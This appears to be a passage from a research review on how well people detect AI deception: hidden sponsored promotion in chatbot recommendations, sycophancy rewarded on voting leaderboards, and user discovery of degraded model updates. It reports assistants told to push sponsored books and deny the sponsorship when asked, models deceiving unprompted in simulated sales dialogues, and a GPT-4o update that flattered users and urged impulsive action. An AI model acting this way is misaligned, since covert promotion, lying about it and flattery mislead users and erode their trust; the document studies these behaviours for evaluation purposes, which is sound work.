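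Some participants asked the chatbot directly. One asked whether it was being paid to advertise, was told no, and later complained that it had lied. Users who ask are relying on an answer from the same system that is doing the promoting. In Salvi and colleagues' experiments, the instructions for the strong and subtle versions also forbade the assistant from disclosing the sponsorship.

### What warnings and labels changed

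In Salvi and colleagues' experiments, telling people about the promotion through a warning and labels raised the share who reported bias from 22.3% to 39.9%. Compared with the search group, the 39.9% rate gives a d′ of 0.93. This value may be too high, because a warning also makes people more suspicious in general, and no group got a warning without promotion. But 87.3% of the books that people named were sponsored, so most of their reports had a real basis.

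Six in ten participants reported no bias even after reading a warning and seeing the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't connect them to the way the chatbot argued. Some participants may also not have considered the promotion biased if the shop had openly announced it. The question asked whether the recommendations seemed biased, so the 39.9% may underestimate how many knew that the chatbot was promoting certain books.

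The labels had little effect on what people chose. With labels, 55.5% took a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with a change between a fall of 15 points and a rise of 4. The labels may have helped somewhat, but they clearly didn't eliminate the effect of the persuasion. The assistant argued for sponsored books as hard with labels as without, and it sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

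At the end, Salvi and colleagues explained the real purpose of the experiment, showed participants which books had been sponsored, and let them reconsider taking the dollar instead of their book. In the persuasion groups, about one in six of those who had kept their book now gave it up, compared with one in thirteen in the search group. The proportion was about the same with or without labels. So people who had already seen the labels reacted as if they had learned something new, perhaps because the explanation described the whole scheme and the labels only marked individual books.

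Users also have to notice the label. About half of the participants who used the labelled version of Tang and colleagues' chatbot didn't notice the "Sponsored" link, and hardly anyone clicked on it. Those who saw labelled ads trusted the chatbot less, which gives a company that earns money from such ads a reason to make the label easy to overlook.

These two experiments tested labels only on chatbots that promoted products openly or often, not on ones instructed to be subtle, where people would need a label most.

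### People are also poor at detecting human lies

Psychologists studied how well people can detect lies long before chatbots existed. In a typical experiment, people judge whether strangers are lying or telling the truth, without special training or equipment. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly classified 47% of lies and 61% of truths.

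If we treat a lie as the signal, the hit rate is 47% and the false alarm rate is 39%, which gives a d′ of 0.20, between the values for subtle and strong persuasion. Bond and DePaulo also report an accuracy "d" of about 0.40, but it isn't comparable to the 0.43 for strong persuasion because it measures how far the average judge is above chance relative to how much judges differ from one another.

The judges in these experiments called 57% of statements true although usually only half were, a tendency researchers call truth bias. This corresponds to a criterion of 0.18, far below the value of about 1.0 for the shoppers choosing books. The judges knew they were supposed to look for lies, while the shoppers had no particular reason to expect deception. People who use a chatbot at home are in the same position as the shoppers, so experiments that ask people to look for deception probably overestimate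 how often they would report it in daily life.

Trusting others is often sensible, because most statements are true. But almost all the experiments in Bond and DePaulo's data used equal numbers of lies and truths, so *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines the data for situations where lies are rarer. If 20 of 1,000 statements were lies, judges with the same hit and false alarm rates would catch about 9 of them and wrongly call 382 true statements lies. A statement they called a lie would have only a 2.4% chance of being one, compared with 2% for any statement.

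Experience seems to help less in detecting lies than it did when radiologists checked an AI's suggestions. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research showing that police officers and other professionals also detect lies poorly. People judging whether someone is lying usually have only the speaker's words and manner to go on, whereas a radiologist can compare the AI's suggestion with the scan.

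People may miss deception because they look for the wrong signs or because there are few useful signs. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested these explanations by combining studies of 66 behaviours. It found that people strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent. If they judge chatbots the same way, they will rarely suspect deception, because even misleading answers are usually fluent and well organised.

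### Does deceptive text contain any signs?

Chatbot users normally have only text to judge by. Software that classifies text as truthful or deceptive is more accurate than people. Loconte and colleagues pooled results for 3,653 such classifiers from 25 years of research and found an average accuracy of 74.4% with equal numbers of true and false statements, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.3. More advanced language models have not clearly improved on this.

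But the classifiers may have learned something other than deception. Only 12% of the research reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, and only 24% of the models were tested on data from a different source. In Miah, Anika and colleagues' *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), three text classifiers trained on the data were right about 86% to 90% of hotel reviews, but only 64% to 68% of statements by people told to lie about someone they liked or disliked. The honest hotel reviews came from travel websites and the false ones from paid writers, so a classifier could score well by recognising the paid writers' style without learning to detect lies in general.

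Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, tried to remove such shortcuts. They had people write arguments for a given statement and say whether they believed it. They counted an argument as deceptive if its writer didn't believe the statement, whether or not it was true. Supposed signs of lying, such as shorter texts and fewer uses of "I", were almost unrelated to deception in these arguments, and classifiers that worked well on older datasets did little better than guessing. The wording of a single argument may therefore not reliably show whether its writer is lying.

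People wrote all these texts, and a language model's deceptive answers could contain more or fewer signs of deception. In Salvi and colleagues' experiments, the strongly persuasive assistant showed clear signs of promotion, but readers had to compare its descriptions of different books to see them. On average, it wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. It often added warnings to the other books or described them in flat, unappealing terms. These two habits were the most strongly associated with people choosing the sponsored book. The assistant rarely gave provably false praise.

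The subtle assistant was told to keep the descriptions similar in length, but it still wrote 29 more words about the sponsored books. It mostly stopped giving the other books flat descriptions, which probably helps explain why it was both less persuasive and harder to notice. A reader going through the books one at a time would have had little reason to object to any description.

Deception can work through omission and emphasis, so checking each sentence for truth will miss some of it. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) instead measured how far a conversation moves the listener's beliefs away from the facts. They simulated conversations between models, such as a seller describing a house to a buyer, and found that models were deceptive in about 26% of turns without being told to deceive. Their measure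 matched human judgments of deception better than counting false statements did. This result shows what people consider deceptive when they assess a conversation, but not whether a real buyer would notice while talking to the seller.

The closest evidence on deceptive explanations comes from Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, in which a trained model's arguments often persuaded readers to accept wrong answers. But nobody had instructed the model to deceive, so the experiment can't show whether deliberate deception is harder to detect than a persuasive mistake.

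Users may be able to weaken hidden promotion even if they don't notice it. In an earlier study of 23 leading models, most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative when their instructions gently favoured it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated part of that study with twelve models and tested what users could do about it. The most effective defence, a short request for a table, cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. A table probably helps because it gives every option the same columns, which makes it harder to praise one and neglect the rest. The test involved no human shoppers, and a company could still instruct its chatbot to leave good alternatives out of the table.

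## Do blind votes and informal tryouts favour the better-behaved model?

Most people compare two chatbots by asking both the same question and going with the answer they like better, without testing for errors or hidden promotion. Public leaderboards collect these choices in large numbers. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor picks the better answer or calls a tie before the site reveals the models' names.

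Hiding the models' names keeps voters from favouring a famous brand. But the site gives voters no criteria for judging answers, so a vote records only which answer someone preferred. If a voter picks a flattering answer, the vote doesn't show whether they missed the flattery or noticed it and liked it anyway.

### How votes become a ranking

Leaderboards usually turn votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of Thurstone's law of comparative judgment. Each AI model gets one score, and the gap between two scores determines how often one should beat the other:

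probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

Two models with equal scores each win half the votes. A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of them, and a 400-point lead gives it odds of ten to one. A computer finds the scores that best fit all the votes, so the method can rank two models that were never compared directly.

A single score per model understates how consistently voters prefer one version of a model over another. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024. Voters called a tie in 44% of comparisons between versions of the same model, compared with 35% for unrelated models. But when they did choose, they favoured one version over the other more consistently than the scores predicted. For example, the scores predicted that yi-large-preview would win 55% of decisive votes against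 yi-large, but it won 65% of 229. Two versions of a model write alike, so voters probably compare them on the few points where they differ. Votes can therefore reveal a fairly small change in a model if voters compare the old and new versions directly.

The votes vary in quality. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out that Arena's published data don't identify voters, so one person may have voted many times. According to *compar:IA* (2026), on the French government's arena of the same name, some visitors may not read both answers carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting. The organisers of a smaller arena, described in *RSI Arena* (2026), kept 1,291 of 1,685 votes after discarding unreliable ones, including those cast too quickly for the voter to have read both answers. Voters there passed 100 of 102 attention checks in which one answer was off-topic, but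 an off-topic answer is much easier to spot than a flattering one.

### Do voters reward agreement?

The best-known early evidence is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). It used 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers had picked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the workers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer the workers chose. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed an answer's chances of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

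Sharma and colleagues also tested 266 common misconceptions. Crowd workers, who weren't allowed to look anything up, chose between an answer that endorsed the misconception and one that corrected and explained it. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The researchers had selected each endorsement from 4,096 attempts for how convincing it was, so an ordinary sycophantic answer would probably have done worse. But the workers were judging replies to somebody else, and a person who held the belief might have liked the correction less.

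Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had an AI grader rate how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The grader matched the majority verdict of human labellers on 92% of test items. They applied it to the Anthropic dataset, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a collection of choices by people in five countries designed for studying differences in values.

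| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic crowd workers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

The last column covers moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid. It shows the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed with the claim more than the other answer did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

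Overall, the preference for agreement is weak, and part of it comes from cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people don't generally reward flattery. But Arena voters strongly preferred agreement when their own moral claims were wrong, which is where sycophancy can do the most harm. Their preference for agreement also roughly doubled, from 7.8 points on low-stakes questions to 16.3 on high-stakes ones.

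The three datasets differ in their voters, questions and instructions, so we can't tell why Community Alignment shows almost no preference for agreement. The gaps also aren't adjusted for other differences between the answers, so some agreeable answers may have won because they were longer or clearer.

### Length, formatting and tone

An answer's length strongly affects whether it wins. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard on which answers won 67% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens longer than their opponent and 20% when they were 2,000 tokens shorter. Slower answers also did better, and Scale AI suspects that people take a long wait as a sign of careful thought.

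In *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent studied about 137,000 French votes from Compar:IA. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its opponent had 19% higher odds of winning, after allowing for other formatting and for which model wrote it. Allowing for length and vocabulary as well reduced this to 11%. In the same analysis, the advantage was 16% when people voted after one message and 3% when they had sent more. Perhaps formatting matters less once people have seen more of a model, but people who continue a conversation may also differ from those who don't.

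Voters also favour cheerful answers. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues (2025) found that very positive answers on Chatbot Arena beat neutral ones 64% of the time. An honest answer that lists the risks in a flat tone may therefore start at a disadvantage, although a cheerful answer can also be honest.

Voters often don't use citations to check an answer. In *Search Arena* (2025), which covers chatbots that search the web, irrelevant citations raised an answer's chances of winning almost as much as citations that supported its claims. But voters on *SciArena* (2025), a site for questions about scientific literature, rewarded supporting citations and penalised irrelevant ones. Length influenced their votes only about half as much as on Chatbot Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) likewise found that people judging answers to research questions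 preferred fewer citations and marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list. The judges in these last two studies may know their subject better or take more care.

The evidence that voters reward confidence itself is weaker. Surge AI describes an Arena voter who chose an answer that treated a 9-inch round cake pan as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch one, which has nearly twice the area. Surge AI blames the answer's confident tone, but a single vote can't show this, and the company sells professionally labelled data, so it has an interest in criticising unpaid voters. Better evidence comes from Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, in which training with a reward based on Arena votes made a model's wrong answers more persuasive.

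### What a style correction can remove

In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024), Arena researchers Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry calculation, as if each had its own score. The corrected score estimates how a model would do against answers of similar length and formatting. The correction moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Chen and colleagues also corrected for emoji and tone, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell.

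A corrected ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. A long answer may win because it covers more, and correcting for length then removes some of the credit for quality along with the bias. In Zilinskas and colleagues' data, correcting for formatting moved one Mistral model from 3rd place to 24th, but the corrected ranking agreed slightly less with each of seven ability benchmarks than the raw one, although all these differences could be due to chance. To find out how much formatting itself matters, an arena would have to show people the same content with different formatting.

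Correcting for agreement would be harder still, because a correction that penalised all agreement would also penalise models for agreeing with users who are right. A computer can count bold words, but to penalise only unwarranted agreement, someone has to check whether each user's claim is true, which the voter often doesn't know. None of these leaderboard studies compared a ranking with a direct measure of how often each model misbehaves, so we don't know how well the two match.

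### A small bias and many votes

Suppose two models give equally good advice, but one also flatters its users, which raises the average rating of its answers by 0.1 standard deviations of a single rating. By Thurstone's formula, the flattering model wins Φ(0.1 ÷ √2) = 52.8% of votes, where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. This is a lead of about 20 points on the leaderboard's scale. If the flattering model is a new version of the other, their ratings will tend to rise and fall together. With the correlation that Bakshi and colleagues estimate for such pairs, the flattering model wins about 54% of votes.

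Nobody would notice such a small advantage in a handful of answers. After 100 votes, the flattering model has only about a 70% chance of being ahead. After 10,000 independent votes, the 95% confidence interval for its share of the vote is 51.8% to 53.8%, so its lead looks certain.

Voters do prefer the flattering model, but its lead does not show that it gives better advice. More votes reduce the random error, but not the 0.1 that comes from flattery.

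More votes can make the wrong ranking more likely. Suppose the honest model gives slightly better advice, worth 0.05 standard deviations to voters. The flatterer still wins 51.4% of votes. After 100 votes, the honest model has about a 35% chance of leading by luck, but after 10,000 its chance is about 0.25%. A company that compares two versions on millions of users faces the same problem. OpenAI ran a smaller comparison of this kind before its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

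### What changes when people know the source

Blind voting removes one large bias. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) showed online workers pairs of texts, one written by a person and one by a language model. When the workers guessed which text was human, they were wrong about half the time for rewritten encyclopedia introductions and persuasive paragraphs, and 43% of the time for news summaries.

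Labels nevertheless strongly affected which text people preferred. For the encyclopedia introductions, people chose the human text 48.8% of the time without labels, 64.8% with correct labels, and 31.6% when the researchers secretly swapped the labels. By Thurstone's formula, the label "Human Generated" increased preference for a text by about 0.6 standard deviations, six times as much as the flattery in the example above. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content*, Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025) similarly found that people's tendency to prefer AI answers was much weaker when they knew an AI had written them.

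Model names may affect people's judgements less than the labels "human" and "AI" do. Still, people who try out a new model at home usually know its name and may have read that it is brilliant or disappointing.

Many ChatGPT users complained that the new GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o. In August 2025, VentureBeat reported, an anonymous developer set up a website where people could compare the two models blind in 5, 10 or 20 rounds. Among those who posted their results on social media, a slight majority had preferred GPT-5. People who used chatbots for emotional support or creative work often still favoured GPT-4o.

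GPT-5 was the less sycophantic model (according to VentureBeat, OpenAI had cut sycophantic responses from 14.5% to under 6%), so the result is mildly encouraging. But the evidence is weak because people chose whether to take part and whether to post their results. The individual results are also unreliable. Someone with no preference has a 50% chance of splitting 20 votes at least as unevenly as 12 to 8, and a five-vote test always produces a winner because an odd number of votes cannot tie.

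The developer told both models to give short answers without formatting, because otherwise it would be too easy to see which was which. This kept people from voting for the model they recognised, but it may also have removed some of what they liked or disliked about each. People voted only for the answer they preferred, so the site didn't test whether they could tell the models apart.

### Choosing a model by feel

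Instead of relying on leaderboards, many people try their own prompts on a model and go by how the answers feel. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied this practice, known as vibe-testing, in *From Feelings to Metrics*. In their survey, 82% of respondents said they had done it, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its scores on standard benchmark tests would suggest.

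The survey had only 51 respondents, all volunteers recruited through social media. Nearly half were AI experts, nearly half had other technical backgrounds, and only 6% were non-technical. Almost all used AI every day, so the figures describe enthusiasts better than ordinary users. The 86% also doesn't show whether the benchmarks or the users were wrong, since a benchmark may miss something important and a user may be responding to a model's tone.

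Respondents most often tried tasks from their own work and compared the answers side by side. Some also gave deliberately vague instructions, repeated a prompt to see whether the answer changed, or kept a set of favourite test prompts. When judging answers, 92% looked at correctness, 59% at clarity and 41% at how well the answer fitted into their work.

Testing a model on familiar tasks is sensible because people know what a good answer looks like. But a few prompts will usually miss a rare fault, and people may be less able to judge answers on subjects they don't know, which are the answers they will later need most.

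Itzhak and colleagues formalise vibe-testing by separating what people ask from how they judge the answers. An AI turns a short description of a user into a profile, rewrites benchmark questions to suit that user, and compares two models' answers from the user's point of view. The researchers tried this on programming problems with four invented users. For a beginner, GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons on the original questions but in 77% on the personalised ones. With neutral rewording, the figure was 6%, so the reversal came from the personalisation.

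The reversal suggests that two people can sensibly reach opposite conclusions about the same models. However, AI judges made these choices. A check with six graduate students supported the judges' verdicts on the original questions but was inconclusive on the personalised ones, where the reversal occurred.

The formal version wouldn't necessarily reveal sycophancy either. Its list of qualities that people look for includes correctness, clarity and trustworthiness, but not whether a model agrees too readily. It also includes "friction", which covers models that keep insisting on something or are hard to steer, so a model that stands by a justified objection could lose points.

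### What votes catch that benchmarks miss

Votes and tryouts can reveal practical faults that don't show up in a benchmark score. On Scale AI's leaderboard, the OpenAI models o3 and o4-mini tended to rank lower than others, and Scale AI noticed that they often returned plain text without headings or lists. A benchmark that checks only the final answer wouldn't penalise the missing formatting, but it matters to people who have to read the response. In the votes, letting Claude models think for longer helped with difficult questions but made little difference to everyday ones.

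People can also judge work that has no single right answer. In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), users submitted their own data and chose between two complete analyses by unnamed models. When users gave reasons for their 2,038 votes, they most often said the winning report was more complete (61%) or more accurate (48%). A test that only checks whether the code runs would miss much of the difference in completeness and accuracy.

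But good presentation may distract people from errors. Sun and colleagues had three AI judges assess 500 of the comparisons. In 37 of them, the judges agreed that one report had better charts while the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these cases, compared with 68% to 78% for the AI judges. With only 37 cases, the users' result is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The AI judges also had an advantage, because they had decided which report was more correct.

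Replacing human voters with AI judges wouldn't solve sycophancy. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people's choices with those of AI systems on pairs of answers that differed in a known bias. The reward models used to train chatbots favoured sycophantic answers about as much as people did, and general-purpose language models acting as judges favoured them more.

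## Who noticed when deployed models changed for the worse?

In April 2025, OpenAI let a small group of ChatGPT users try an update to GPT-4o, and their reactions were favourable. Four days after the general release began, OpenAI was withdrawing the update because it was too sycophantic. This incident and two later ones at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are unusually well documented. In all three, the company's own tests had given little or no warning.

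### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI had tested the update on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness with offline evaluations, which are automated tests on fixed sets of questions. Experienced model designers had also spent time talking to the model. OpenAI had given the new version to some users in an A/B test and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired answers and how they used ChatGPT. It had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for a while.

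The automated tests looked good and the users seemed happy. Only some of the designers felt something was slightly off, and OpenAI overruled them.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

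A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because extra votes don't remove a bias towards flattery. The designers were right to be uneasy, but their concern was vague, and OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI now considers the release a mistake, but this was harder to see beforehand, because a company that held back every update that felt slightly off to someone would probably hold back many good ones.

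Users may have found the fault so soon after the release only because so many people were using the model. Suppose one conversation in 5,000 goes so badly wrong that anyone would recognise it. A tester who has 100 conversations has a 2% chance of seeing one. Ten million conversations would produce 2,000 of them, and users need to post only a few to make the problem widely known. OpenAI has not published the real figures, but the quick discovery is weak evidence about a typical user, who may have noticed nothing or enjoyed the praise.

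OpenAI also hadn't told users what to look for. It expected the change to be fairly subtle, so it didn't actively announce the update, and its release notes contained little detail.

### Claude, August and September 2025

Four months later, Claude got worse because of bugs in the systems that run it. learn-anthropic.pages.dev's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a condensed copy of Anthropic's account, gives the shares of traffic affected. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong servers. On Google's cloud service,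 the error affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests.

Two more bugs began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code. The other sometimes dropped the most probable next token, so Claude continued with a less probable one. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time. Anthropic confirmed this bug in the small model Haiku 3.5. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4, but as a precaution it also undid the responsible change in that model.

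Users noticed the decline before Anthropic's tests detected it. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that by late August developers were sharing examples of broken code and contradictory answers on Reddit, X and YouTube. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day the routing error spread, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two. Anthropic wrote in its status report *Model output quality* (2025) that it had opened an investigation in the first week of September, and it thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs. It fixed the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after it began.

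These users were right that Claude had got worse, but some guessed the wrong cause, suspecting that Anthropic was saving computing power or had secretly swapped the model. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand.

According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the reports at first looked like normal variation. One reason is that the routing error was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually did too. Some people therefore got repeated bad answers while most saw nothing unusual.

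Anthropic's tests were poorly suited to catching such faults. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. When it recovers, a test that scores only the finished task gives full marks, even though a user watching it work would see the mistake.

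A rare fault also barely changes an average score. If Anthropic had sent 500 test questions through the faulty routing in mid-August, about four would have reached the wrong servers. Even if the fault had caused wrong answers to half of those, the score would have dropped by only 0.4 percentage points. Privacy rules also made the cause harder to find, because they limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

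### Claude Code, March and April 2026

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained for about six weeks. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. These changes did not affect developers who used the same models through the API.

| Change | In effect | What users experienced | What Anthropic's tests had shown |
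|---|---|---|---|
| Less thinking by default | 4 March to 7 April | Claude seemed less intelligent | Slightly lower intelligence, much shorter waits |
| A bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools | No problem |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | No problem at first, later a 3% drop on one evaluation |

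Anthropic had accepted the known drawback of less thinking because long waits sometimes made the program appear frozen. It explained the change in a message inside Claude Code, so users knew that something was different. Some soon reported that Claude felt less intelligent, but most users kept the lower setting even after Anthropic made it easier to see and change. They may have been content with it or never thought about it, so the complaints don't show that most users noticed a decline.

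The deletion bug was much harder to find, and Anthropic took more than a week to identify its cause. It affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and it got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and the staff's own use of the product. An unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed the model's thinking also suppressed the bug in most sessions, which hid it from testers. Users who called Claude forgetful had described the symptom accurately. Some also complained that they were reaching their usage limits too fast, which Anthropic believes was caused by the same bug.

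The instruction to write less limited Claude to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without seeing a decline. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a wider range of tests and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. On one test, the instruction lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%, and Anthropic immediately withdrew it.

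Hardly anyone could have noticed an average drop of that size by counting failures. A programmer whose tasks used to succeed 80% of the time would have had about seven failures in 30 tasks instead of six. Some kinds of work may have suffered much more than the average, and shorter answers are easy to notice. But Anthropic doesn't say in its account whether anyone outside the company had identified this change as harmful.

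Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March and found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the symptoms varied greatly depending on when people used Claude Code and which features they needed. Two of the three changes overlapped for twelve days, but none was in effect in the current version between 10 and 16 April. Anyone who thought Claude Code was failing in those days was either running an older version or reacting to something else.

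### Complaints without a clear fault

Users also complain when investigators find no major fault. In April 2024, people said that Claude 3 had declined since its launch. Willison (2024) quotes Jason Clinton of Anthropic, who replied that every server was loading the same unchanged model file and running the same software at the same temperature. The complaints were probably a false alarm, but the 2025 bugs described above show that a model can give worse answers when only the systems around it have changed.

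OpenAI got similar complaints about its programming tool Codex after launching the model GPT-5-Codex in September 2025, and assigned a team to look for the cause full-time. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team found several small problems but no single large one that would explain a steady decline. For example, some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

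The team also found that Codex could get worse for a user even if the model stayed the same. When a conversation becomes too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a summary and continues from that. Performance falls with each summary, and a growing share of sessions used them. Users were also connecting more outside tools to Codex, although OpenAI recommends simple set-ups for the best results. Some users who complained that OpenAI had weakened the model may therefore have been getting worse results for these reasons instead.

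*GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, by Editor J, describes a later wave of complaints that GPT-5.5 was performing worse in Codex. On 15 May 2026, the head of Codex said that his team was investigating. The next day he announced that they had fixed two issues that could explain a decline over the previous 48 hours or so. OpenAI did not say what the issues were. Editor J also describes users who still considered Opus 4.7 degraded in May, three weeks after Anthropic had withdrawn the harmful instruction. They may have been reacting to another fault or to the model's reputation.

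快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, says that users report some loss of intelligence within days of every new release. After the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Chinese users complained that OpenAI was sending their questions to weaker models. Some said that an update on 15 September had reduced the problem but not ended it. The article relies on forum posts, so it can't establish whether the model had changed.

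Users complained about Claude Fable 5.1 even sooner after its release. Anthropic released it on 1 September, and The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) quotes complaints from that day and the next, along with some users who defended the release. Nobody can learn much about a model's rare faults in two days. A week earlier, The AI Downside's *‘It Answers in Poetry Now’* (2026) had collected posts by users of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT who all found their chatbot wordier and less reliable. The site exists to document the downsides of AI, so its selection doesn't show how common these opinions are. All three products may have become wordier, but if some users are always dissatisfied, the same posts would appear even without a change.

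### What a wave of complaints is worth

Treated as a detector, the public has a hit rate and a false alarm rate like any other judge. Suppose that 1 update in 20 makes a model worse, and that a wave of complaints follows 90% of the bad updates and 60% of the harmless ones. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Among 1,000 updates, the result would be:

| | Complaint wave | No wave | Total |
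|---|---|---|---|
| Bad updates | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless updates | 570 | 380 | 950 |

Only 45 of the 615 waves of complaints, or about 7%, follow a bad update. The chance of a bad update was already 5% before any complaints, so a wave raises it only slightly. An absence of complaints is more informative because it lowers the chance to 1.3%, but this holds only for faults that people complain about.

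In this example, the public has a d′ of about 1.0 and a criterion of −0.77, so it can tell bad updates from harmless ones to some degree but complains very readily. A company could choose to respond only to the largest waves of complaints. If those waves follow 5% of harmless updates, they would follow 27% of bad ones at the same d′. Only 22% of the large waves would then follow bad updates, and the company would miss nearly three quarters of the bad updates.

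The answer also depends on how often updates go wrong. If one in three were bad, 43% of ordinary waves would follow a bad update. The incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that faults are not extremely rare in programming tools, but the rate is unknown because nobody has counted the harmless updates.

The content of complaints can be much more informative than their number. A working model almost never puts Thai characters into an English answer, so even a few reports of this are strong evidence of a fault. A complaint that the model "feels dumber" could be due to a bad update, a hard task or the user having a bad day. Anthropic says it was able to find the faults in Claude Code because people submitted feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. OpenAI's Codex team improved its feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the conversation and hardware involved,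 then worked through more than 100 reports a day.

Sycophancy seldom leaves such obvious evidence. A flattering answer is usually in good English and on topic, and may please the person who gets it. If an update made a chatbot slightly more willing to endorse weak business plans, the woman with the café would have no error message to post.

### Faults that nobody noticed

This record includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so it can't show what share of harmful changes users miss. If users noticed 30 of every 100 harmful changes, only those 30 could appear in the record, and it would look the same as if there had been 30 changes and users had noticed them all. The known delays are also biased toward short ones, because a fault that takes three years to notice is missing from the record until then.

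The known faults are also unusually easy to notice. Programmers can run the code Claude writes and see whether it works, and many use the same tool for hours every day. OpenAI called the new GPT-4o "noticeably more sycophantic". Still, the routing error in Claude continued at a low level for 24 days, until the change on 29 August made it up to twenty times as common. Without that change, it might have lasted much longer.

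Claude Opus 5's unexplained shift towards neutral scores on five days in September 2026 is known only because Vasilyev happened to be asking it the same questions twice a day and recording the answers.

The record also understates how well the companies' tests work. When a test catches a bad update before release, users never see it and the company has little reason to publish an account. The published accounts therefore come mostly from cases where testing failed, and they can't show how often it succeeded. They also don't cover every fault that users found, since a company may fix a problem without explaining it, as OpenAI did in May 2026.

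To learn how often people notice changes, researchers have to make the changes themselves and record them. Mohanty and colleagues did this in their face-recognition experiment, so they could show that participants' reports of a change were no better than guesses.

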